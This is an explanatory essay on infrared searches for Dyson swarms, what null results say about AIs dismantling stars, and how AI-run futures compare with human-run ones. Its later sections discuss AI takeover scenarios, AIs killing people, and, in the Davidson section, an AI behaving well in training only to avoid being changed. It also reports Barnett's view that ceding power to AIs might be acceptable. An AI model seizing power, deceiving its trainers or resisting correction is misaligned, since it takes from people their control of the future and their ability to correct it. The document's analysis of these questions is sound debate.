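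Only about 320,000 stars had usable detections in both of WISE's long-wavelength bands, and 11,243 of those fitted a swarm model well. Removing weak signals, stars in glowing clouds and stars that looked young left 368. Suazo and colleagues inspected these by eye and found that 328 were blends, in which light from another object overlapped the star's. Seven stars remained at the end of the search, labelled A to G. All are M dwarfs, which are small, dim, reddish stars. More detailed fits implied swarms blocking between 3% and 16% of each star's light.

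Even these seven were doubtful because WISE's images are blurry. At its longest wavelength, WISE blurs a point of light over about 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like part of the star. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion used networks of radio telescopes to study candidate G. They found a galaxy with an active black hole more than five arcseconds from the star, and the long-wavelength light WISE had detected came from that galaxy.

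*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examined the other six candidates and three the project found later, H, I and J. The team checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star and looked for faint galaxies in deeper images. Candidate D seemed the least contaminated of the original stars and had the smallest offset of all.

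The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that each star's extra infrared light comes from a galaxy that appears about one arcsecond from it. A swarm of the kind proposed would have spanned less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, too small for Webb to separate from the star. The galaxies' spectra also show that they are billions of light-years away.

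| Candidate | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images and spectra trace the infrared excess to background galaxies |
| G | Radio images and infrared positions point to a background galaxy |
| B and C | Strong archival evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | A radio source almost in line with the star suggests a galaxy |
| F, H and J | Ambiguous signs of a background galaxy |
| I | Little evidence of a galaxy, and no Webb observation planned in the same programme |

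The Webb programme also includes candidate A, but Zackrisson and colleagues report only on D and E. The evidence against I is weak, but the result for D shows that this is not a strong reason to favour I. Archival data had given no clear sign of a galaxy behind D either.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 search underestimated this problem. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. The 2024 estimate applied that chance only to the stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives a few accidental alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. Other checks would have removed many of these, so 60 is too high, but a search of that size could easily produce seven accidental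 alignments.

Similar galaxies could explain every candidate, though Zackrisson and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. If these galaxies are all of one rare dusty type, that type would have to number at least 0.5 per square degree of sky, and an earlier survey found only 0.032. However, that survey counted brighter galaxies, and faint ones are usually much more common. The lack of radio signals from most of the candidates is also consistent with this type of galaxy. Ren and colleagues checked 144 known examples and found radio detections for only 12.

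Even if galaxies explain all ten, the 2024 search wouldn't rule out swarms around its five million stars. Its filters were designed to find good candidates and could have rejected real swarms. The search also started with stars that Gaia had detected in visible light. In the simplest version of the prediction, an AI would capture all of a star's light, so the search would have missed that star.

### What finding nothing counts against

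The argument from the empty searches against the prediction goes roughly like this. If all four of the following claims were true, astronomers should have found altered stars:

1. Civilisations are common in the places astronomers have searched.
2. They build AIs that take over.
3. Those AIs enclose stars or take them apart.
4. The searches could detect the result.

Astronomers have found no engineered stars, so at least one of the claims is false. The searches can't show which one, and only the third is about what AIs do with stars.

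Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the third claim a probability of 80% and each of the others 90%, treats them as independent, and thinks that a search would certainly succeed if all four were true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 58%. Finding nothing rules that out, and the probability of the third claim falls to

(0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 52%.

This person should now be much less confident that AIs alter stars. But if they had suspected that civilisations were rare and given the first claim only 10%, the chance that all four claims were true would have been about 6%. Finding nothing would then have lowered their confidence in the third claim only from 80% to 79%.

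The searches also can't distinguish a misaligned AI from a civilisation that kept control of its machines, because either would give off the same heat if it enclosed its stars. If the results are evidence that AIs don't enclose stars, they are similarly strong evidence that other civilisations don't.

### Expansion too fast to see

Civilisations could be rare enough that there are no others in our galaxy, or even in the 100,000 galaxies that Griffith and colleagues examined. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed a version of this explanation, usually called the "grabby aliens" model, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In this model, grabby civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they control, and stop new civilisations from arising there.

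The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. If life has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that a planet has produced one by time *t* rises in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Planets that stay habitable for longer are therefore much more likely to produce one. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues argue that we are early because grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and no new ones can appear after that. The puzzle is weaker if planets around small stars can't support advanced life.

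"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand so fast that the first light from a settled region arrives only shortly before the settlers do.

The faster an alien civilisation expands, the smaller the region from which people could see it before it reached them. If it expands at a fraction β of the speed of light, its settlements fill a sphere with β times the radius of the sphere its light has reached. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the unsettled share of the lit sphere is 1 − β³, and people could see the aliens only from that part.

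| Speed of expansion | Share of the lit region still unsettled | Warning at a distance of one billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 88% | 1 billion years |
| 80% of light speed | 49% | 250 million years |
| 99% of light speed | 3% | 10 million years |

Armstrong and Sandberg's fission and fusion probes travel at 50% and 80% of the speed of light, so this explanation works well only if AIs can travel considerably faster. Hanson and colleagues chose the speed in their model partly to fit the fact that we see no aliens, so that fact isn't independent evidence for the model.

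The model does show why we can learn so little from our own Sun. If an expanding AI had reached the solar system long ago, it would probably have prevented humans from existing. We can also learn little from most of the Milky Way, since an AI that started anywhere in it more than a few million years ago could have reached us by now. Searches of nearby stars are therefore better at testing for AIs that take a few stars and stop than for those that keep expanding. Searches of other galaxies test for AIs that fill their own galaxy but don't quickly cross to the next.

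### Cold matter and waiting

There might also be AIs nearby that don't look like warm swarms. A sphere at 30 kelvin would radiate most strongly at about 97 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest band, at 22 micrometres. An AI that took its star apart and stored the hydrogen might give off almost no heat. A commenter on the website Centauri Dreams suggested looking for places in the galaxy's arms with very few stars, where the gravity of the stored gas would still bend light from behind it. The infrared searches can't detect stars dismantled this way, so they have little bearing on Taylor's prediction that AI will dismantle the Sun, unless the AI works fast enough to produce a lot of heat.

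Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be waiting for the universe to get colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Empty space is now about 2.7 kelvin and should cool to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin as the universe expands. By Landauer's limit, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it. Only an extremely patient AI would do this, because it would have to wait more than a trillion years.

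Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a rebuttal in 2019. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer, and the original argument relied on the assumption that this disorder had to go into the background of space as heat. But the universe today is full of things that aren't yet as disordered as they could be, and a computer can move its disorder into them instead. For example, gas squeezed into one half of a tank can take up disorder as it spreads into the other half. The computer can erase one bit for each bit of order the gas loses, and this ratio doesn't improve as space gets colder. The total number of bits it can erase is limited by how much order is left, so an AI gains nothing like a factor of 10³⁰ by waiting.

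This removes the main reason to wait, although an AI could still have others. Even under the original hypothesis, it would have to secure its resources early, before rivals took them or cosmic expansion carried them away. It might also want to stop stars from burning their hydrogen, which should visibly change the sky. But fusion turns less than 1% of hydrogen's mass into energy, so an AI that expected to find a way to use the rest might put a few machines around each star and leave it shining. No infrared search so far could tell such a star from an untouched one.

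## How AI-run futures compare with human-run ones

Humans who kept control of their AI might also build a swarm around the Sun. Much of the discussion under *On eating the sun* was about whether they would or should then take the Sun apart.

### Whether people would use the Sun

Matolcsi thought humans probably wouldn't, and shouldn't, rush to dismantle the Earth and the Sun. In any roughly democratic system that respected human rights, he argued, many people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies and raising children there, and natural selection would favour the groups that did. He couldn't imagine 51% of voters agreeing to turn Earth into a factory, and he doubted they would agree to dismantle the Sun within a few years even if they were given an artificial sky. He expected a government that did so anyway to rule everything else badly too.

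His other reason was caution. Even if no AI takes over, people may not be able to fully trust the first very powerful AIs with tasks they don't understand. Telling such an AI to copy everyone's mind into a computer and take the Sun apart could be a mistake that nobody could undo. Waiting uses up very little of the Sun, which fuses about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg of hydrogen a year, or one part in 100 billion of its mass. (Matolcsi said one part in a billion, which is about 100 times too high and makes his own case look weaker than it is.)

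Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, thought Matolcsi was "wildly wrong" about what would happen over 10,000 years. He argued that hundreds of generations would each have to turn down enormous opportunities out of attachment to a particular arrangement of planets. He also expected that most people who stayed on Earth would do so because they didn't want to be copied into computers, which he thinks is much more common than wanting to keep the literal Sun. In his view, these people would have the most to gain from replacing the Sun with something less wasteful, because they would find it hard to move to other stars.

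Matolcsi agreed that a growing population would eventually need more resources, but he expected people to limit its growth first. He estimated that if couples averaged 2.2 children, the universe would run out of atoms to support people in 50,000 years. At that rate, with 28 years between generations and today's energy use per person, humanity would need the Sun's whole output much sooner, after about 9,000 years, which is close to Taylor's deadline. This is harder to avoid because selection on Earth favours the groups that have the most children.

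Raemon expected people's tastes to change long before that, since no culture has lasted 10,000 years. Raemon thought that within 1,000 years most people would be running on computers and would have experienced far more than 1,000 years of life, while biological humans might be less than 0.1% of the solar system's population and have little bargaining power. Matolcsi replied that past cultures changed in a world where everyone died. If ageing ends, people alive today could still be most of Earth's population, and he doubted they would ever agree to destroy the Sun. He also thought digital people shouldn't have a say in what happens to the solar system, since they could move to another star.

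As a compromise, Raemon suggested removing much of the Sun's material and moving Earth closer to what was left. By the rough rule mentioned earlier, a Sun with half its mass would give off an eleventh as much light, so Earth would have to orbit at about 0.3 AU to stay as warm. A year would last about 85 days, and Earth would probably lose the Moon, because the Sun's stronger pull would make the Moon's orbit unstable. Another commenter suggested using mirrors in space to bring Earth more light.

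### Paying to keep it

Matolcsi also proposed letting people who wanted to keep the Sun compensate those who didn't. Everyone alive when superintelligence arrives would get an equal share of the universe, which they could trade or give away, and a constitution would forbid things like torture. He estimated that delaying space settlement by a year loses about a billionth of the reachable universe, and that 160 people could make up for this by each giving up a tenth of their share. With eight billion owners, those tenths add up to two billionths of the universe, about twice the loss. At that rate, 10,000 families of about three people could keep the Sun for 200 years. Keeping it for 10,000 years would take 1.6 million people, or one in every 5,000.

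This makes up for what people lose by settling other galaxies later, but not for the Sun's value to people who live near it. However, at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so each person's share would be more than 100 billion. Someone who wanted to keep the Sun could offer a neighbour thousands of stars in exchange. The neighbour might refuse if those stars were all millions of light-years away, though Matolcsi expected people on Earth to be rich enough to have matter brought in from other stars.

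*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a different arrangement, in which each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. Anyone who collected more than that would have to rent the extra through a central database where owners set their prices. Each share would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or some 2,000 times what humanity uses now. Owners could refuse to rent, but if 1% did, a Dyson swarm could still collect the other 99% of the light. The plan would need a separate law to protect the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would also give almost everyone a financial reason to want a swarm.

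Even Matolcsi, the main defender of the Sun in the discussion, imagined people dismantling Alpha Centauri. Raemon thought it important to build a Dyson swarm even if it made people uncomfortable, provided that Earth still got enough light. So using stars on a huge scale isn't a sign that an AI is misaligned. It matters more how the builders use the energy and material, and whether anyone had a chance to object.

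### Seven kinds of future

In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven bins by how good they would be. The table summarizes his definitions and lists AI-run futures that might belong in each bin.

| Bin | Definition | An AI-run future that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value | Successors whose lives are about as good as lives can be |
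| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run glorious human civilisations | Successors with rich and varied lives |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as using the same computers to run lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Successors with ordinary, pleasant lives |
| Conscious Meh | Contains a lot of experience and is no worse than an empty universe | Vast numbers of minds that feel very little |
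| Unconscious Meh | Contains little or no experience | Galaxies of paperclips |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | Vast numbers of digital workers that suffer |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | An AI that tries to cause as much suffering as possible |

Soares uses computronium as the benchmark for both Weak Utopia and Pretty Good. If an AI turned every star within reach into computers, the resulting future could fall into any of the seven bins, depending on what the AI ran on them.

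The scale is less useful for someone who mainly cares about people alive today. Suppose an AI lets everyone on Earth flourish and fills the rest of the reachable universe with paperclips. One happy planet among 10²¹ stars adds very little experience to the total, so this future belongs in Unconscious Meh. So do futures where the AI kills everyone, whether it then fills the universe with paperclips or never leaves Earth.

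Soares thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would, by default, turn the reachable universe into a wasteland without value. He gives Strong Dystopia less than a 0.5% chance in every scenario he considers, because it would require something actively trying to make the future as bad as possible. He thinks milder dystopias would be fairly rare too. But even a very small chance can dominate a comparison if the outcome is bad enough. If someone thinks Strong Dystopia is 1,000 times as bad as Strong Utopia is good, a 0.4% chance of it is four times as bad as a guaranteed Strong Utopia is good.

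### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

In *Losing the Future*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the future they fear. Ten thousand years from now, every star within 10,000 light-years of Earth has a shell around it that harvests its energy, and nobody is happy about it.

They argue that features of human minds will exist in the distant future mainly if something wants them to. An AI might also keep consciousness if it were the most efficient way to think, but their best guess is that it isn't. Pleasure and pain wouldn't have made Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, play more efficiently. Even an AI that started out conscious might remove that trait if it didn't serve its goals. They also point out that in the 2000s many people insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron.

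Soares made a similar point in 2022 with an imaginary time machine. The machine tries a random series of actions and resets time unless the result is a universe full of paperclips. People inside that universe would see only the attempt that worked, in which factories and space probes seem to overcome every obstacle, even though the machine never thinks. This shows that achieving a difficult goal doesn't logically require consciousness. But nobody can build the machine, and a real AI would have to think. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that we don't yet know whether that much thinking requires consciousness.

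They say there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. Even a low chance could mean a lot of expected happiness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI wants happy experiences, and that if it does, it fills the reachable universe with them. Someone who values only the total amount of happiness should then expect an AI-run future to be worth about a tenth of the best possible future.

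Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they value other things besides happiness. If an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much pleasure as possible, they would call this an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with what could have been. They want a future with people who care about one another and live full and varied lives. On their view, an AI that had learned only one of humanity's values could still create a future without most of what matters.

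The AI's goal also affects how likely it is to create conscious minds. An AI that wanted to write out the digits of π could fill a Sun's worth of computers with memory that isn't conscious. An AI that used the same computers to create as many minds as possible could produce more happiness or suffering than Earth has ever contained, so its goal could lead to the best outcomes or the worst.

### Successors we might be glad of

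Christiano distinguishes two ways an AI-run future could be good. The AI might share our preferences and do roughly what we would have wanted. Or it might flourish on its own terms, in a way we could be happy about even though it wanted different things. Such flourishing could make up for part of what we would lose in a takeover, but only if it had value.

Soares doesn't think a good future has to be human. He would like people to build strange new minds and befriend them. He imagines ant-like aliens who would happily kill humans and lay eggs in their bodies if a treaty backed by force didn't stop them. He would still want people to treat these aliens fairly and be glad they existed. But he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at 1:2 or 1:3 against, and he expects AIs built with current methods to have less in common with humans than aliens would, because the aliens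 would at least have evolved.

Tom Davidson of Forethought disagrees about the AIs. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he expects even an AI that seizes power to want things that people would recognise as broadly good. This is because he argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both people and AIs learn to use, and he thinks developers will try hard to give AIs good values and largely succeed. He says such an AI might waste large parts of the future but still create a great deal of value.

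An AI could learn what people mean by "friendship" or "discovery" without wanting either. But training on human examples seems more likely to produce goals that involve them than goals that involve tiny titanium cubes, an example Yudkowsky and Soares use. The more an AI's goals come from imitating people rather than from scoring well on automatic tests, the more likely it seems that its successors would have lives we could value.

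The AI researcher Matthew Barnett suggests that losing power to AIs might be good from an impartial point of view, if it happened gradually and peacefully. He was commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), a paper about how humans could lose control step by step without any AI seizing it. Barnett compares such a loss of power to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which most people don't regret. The comparison works only if AIs can benefit from power in a way that matters morally, as the rest of the population could when the aristocrats lost it. It also doesn't justify an AI takeover, which by definition happens against people's will.

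### Comfort without control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a likely result of current AI development is that people survive in comfort but never get more than a tiny share of the universe. This requires AIs to care about humanity at least slightly, which they might learn from human writing or from partly successful attempts to align them. People might care this much about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, and would probably not let it die out if saving it was safe and took very few resources.

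People in a small reserve kept by a superintelligence could have extremely good lives. The AI would have ample technology and skill and be limited only by matter, so it could run the reserve as well as physics allowed. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a mature superintelligence wouldn't need human labour or anything else that required treating people badly. This argument is less reassuring about digital minds, which an AI might create to do work and treat as badly as was useful.

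People in the reserve would still lose a lot in the long run. Nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take too much matter. After the stars burned out, a small stock of resources would limit how many people could live and for how long.

The reserve would also have to last. If the chance that the AIs stop protecting people is the same each year, it must be below about 7 in 10 billion for people to have an even chance of surviving a billion years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on AIs being competent and coordinated enough to keep their values from drifting. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes people handing more and more power to AIs even if each AI does what its user wants, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive long after that.

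Humanity might also survive in a way that people wouldn't choose. In the comments, the author conceded that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs acting as the first society. Another commenter cited AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, in which an AI stores scans of people's brains. Storing scans of everyone would take almost no resources, so an AI with only a slight interest in people might see no reason to do more.

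### What people would do with the same stars

Soares is fairly optimistic about people left to themselves. He imagined that humans never build superintelligence and never lose their territory to aliens, and gave these odds for the result:

10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0,

in the order of the table, from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia. That is about an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia. He thinks people would do well as long as groups could always leave and try a new way of living somewhere else. If they couldn't, he sees a large risk of a permanent bad regime.

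But he thinks that people without superintelligence would probably lose their territory. He gives a 50% chance that aliens eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that they keep control. Together, these figures imply only about a 16% chance that people stay in control and reach at least a Weak Utopia. This is one reason he wants humanity to build superintelligence once people know how to do so safely.

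Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025) is less optimistic about how well people would use the stars. It argues that a future could seem wonderful to the people in it and still lose most of its potential value through a single serious mistake. Suppose the value of the future depends on five separate questions, such as how to treat digital minds and how many people to create. If civilisation gets 60% of the possible value on each, and the results multiply, it ends up with 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the value it could have had.

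This is slightly less than the 10% in the earlier example of an AI that might want happy experiences. Both figures come from invented numbers, so they aren't evidence that the two futures are equally good. But they illustrate that even if an AI would waste most of the future, people might not do better. The multiplication leaves out one advantage people have. If they keep arguing and are free to change course, they can correct some of their mistakes before settling distant galaxies makes them permanent.

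The proposals for dividing the Sun show how easily this mistake could happen. Matolcsi would give a basic income to all biological people but not to digital ones, because they are too easy to mass-produce. *Splitting the Sun Equally* gives an example of the same problem, in which someone makes a million copies of themselves to gain more shares of sunlight, then shuts down all but one. Both have a good practical reason for treating digital people differently. But if trillions of digital people can feel as much as anyone else, a rule that leaves them with nothing could be one of the worst injustices in history.

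### If one person took over

A single person or a small group might also use AI to seize power. Humans would then run the future, but most people would have no say in it. Davidson compares this with an AI takeover in what he calls a rough research note, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

He starts with how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and life still does. Developers reward AIs for being helpful and kind, and can watch them far more closely than society watches people. He thinks today's AIs already live up to human moral standards better than most people do.

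But whoever takes over the world is unlikely to be an average human or an average AI. Davidson points out that we know roughly how much people's values vary, but much less about what future AIs will value. So the AIs that take over could be worse than the people who do, even if AIs are better on average.

For example, suppose we score values on a scale where the average human gets 0 and the average AI gets 1. Scores spread around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 3 for AIs. If everyone who scores below −1 tries to take over and nobody else does, the humans who try average −1.5 and the AIs that try average −2.8.

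Davidson then argues that this is the wrong way to decide who takes over. Anyone who cares only about results, even someone with excellent goals, has a reason to want power. Respect for the law, property and other people's freedom stops most people from seizing it. An AI that takes over has clearly failed to learn that respect, but it may still have learned good goals.

The next table shows how much this matters if the same share of humans and AIs take over as before, but do so because they lack respect for others' rights. The correlation measures how closely that respect goes with good values, where 1 means the two go together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

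| Correlation between respect for others' rights and good values | Average score of humans who take over | Average score of AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.44 for both | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.3 for both | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 for humans, 0.3 for AIs | −1.2 | −0.1 |

If the correlation is the same for both, AIs score higher when it is below about 0.44. The last row is closest to Davidson's view. He thinks a person who seizes the world is likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless, while AIs might fail to learn obedience for reasons that have little to do with their other values. Someone who thinks a takeover shows that the AI's whole training went wrong will find the first row more convincing. They could also point out that an AI might behave well in training only to avoid being changed, so the average AI might score much lower than 1.

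Davidson also thinks a human ruler is more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and more likely to make disastrous mistakes in dealing with threats from other powerful agents. The ruler could avoid these mistakes by taking an AI's advice. Some people behave badly mainly because it helps them get ahead, so a ruler with total power and unlimited wealth might become kinder.

Davidson's biggest worry about his own argument is that future AIs will spend much more of their training on tasks that computers mark automatically, such as writing software. This might teach them to use resources well, to keep making progress, to want to solve hard problems and to avoid anything the task doesn't require. Those habits are useful in an employee, but they could make an AI that controlled the solar system reluctant to leave sunlight unused. He thinks such AIs would be more likely to use the future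 for something of almost no value to people.

A human ruler might use the Sun as well. One person's selfish wants would probably take only a tiny part of its output, and the ruler's other wishes would determine how the rest was used. A ruler who cared even a little about creating happy people might devote billions of stars to it, having no better use for them. A ruler who wanted monuments or revenge could use the stars for that instead. But most people like friendship, love and games, so a human ruler would probably leave at least some happy people in the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't expect an AI to do so.

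### How the ranking depends on what someone values

People who agree on what each kind of ruler would do could still rank the futures differently. The table compares four futures by what someone might care about most.

| What matters most | People settle the stars | An AI keeps people comfortable on Earth and fills the stars with lifeless machines | An AI kills everyone and fills the stars with happy minds | An AI kills everyone and fills the stars with lifeless machines |
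|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Good | Good | Terrible | Terrible |
| Total happiness, whoever feels it | Very good if people create many happy minds | Almost worthless | Very good | Worthless |
| Full and varied lives | Very good | A tiny part of what was possible | Poor if the minds are all alike | Worthless |
| Preventing extreme suffering | Risky | Fairly safe | Risky | Safe once everyone is dead |
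| Humanity's right to choose its future | Good | Bad | Very bad | Very bad |

Someone who cares only about total happiness should care more about whether those in control will create happy minds than about who they are. For that person, an AI that created happy minds could be better than a democracy that voted to leave the stars alone. Someone who cares most about people alive now needn't worry much about other galaxies. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people, which would give that person a strong reason to prefer a human dictator, unless the dictator was likely to kill unusually many people.

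Lifeless machines can't suffer, so someone who cared only about preventing suffering would prefer a universe full of paperclips to one full of people, even if nearly all of those people were happy. Few people care only about suffering, but someone who gives it a lot of weight may agree with Davidson that a human dictator is worse than an AI, because only the dictator is likely to want anyone to suffer.

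Most people care about several of these things, and they may have to decide how many distant happy lives would make up for losing control of their own future. Their answer could depend on what they think the alternative is. For example, if an AI killed everyone but stopped at one planet, aliens could still use the stars. Soares guesses that a random alien civilisation would use them much better than a misaligned AI would. If he is right, a misaligned AI that left the stars alone would damage the long-term future less than one that turned them into computers, but the people it had killed would be no better off.
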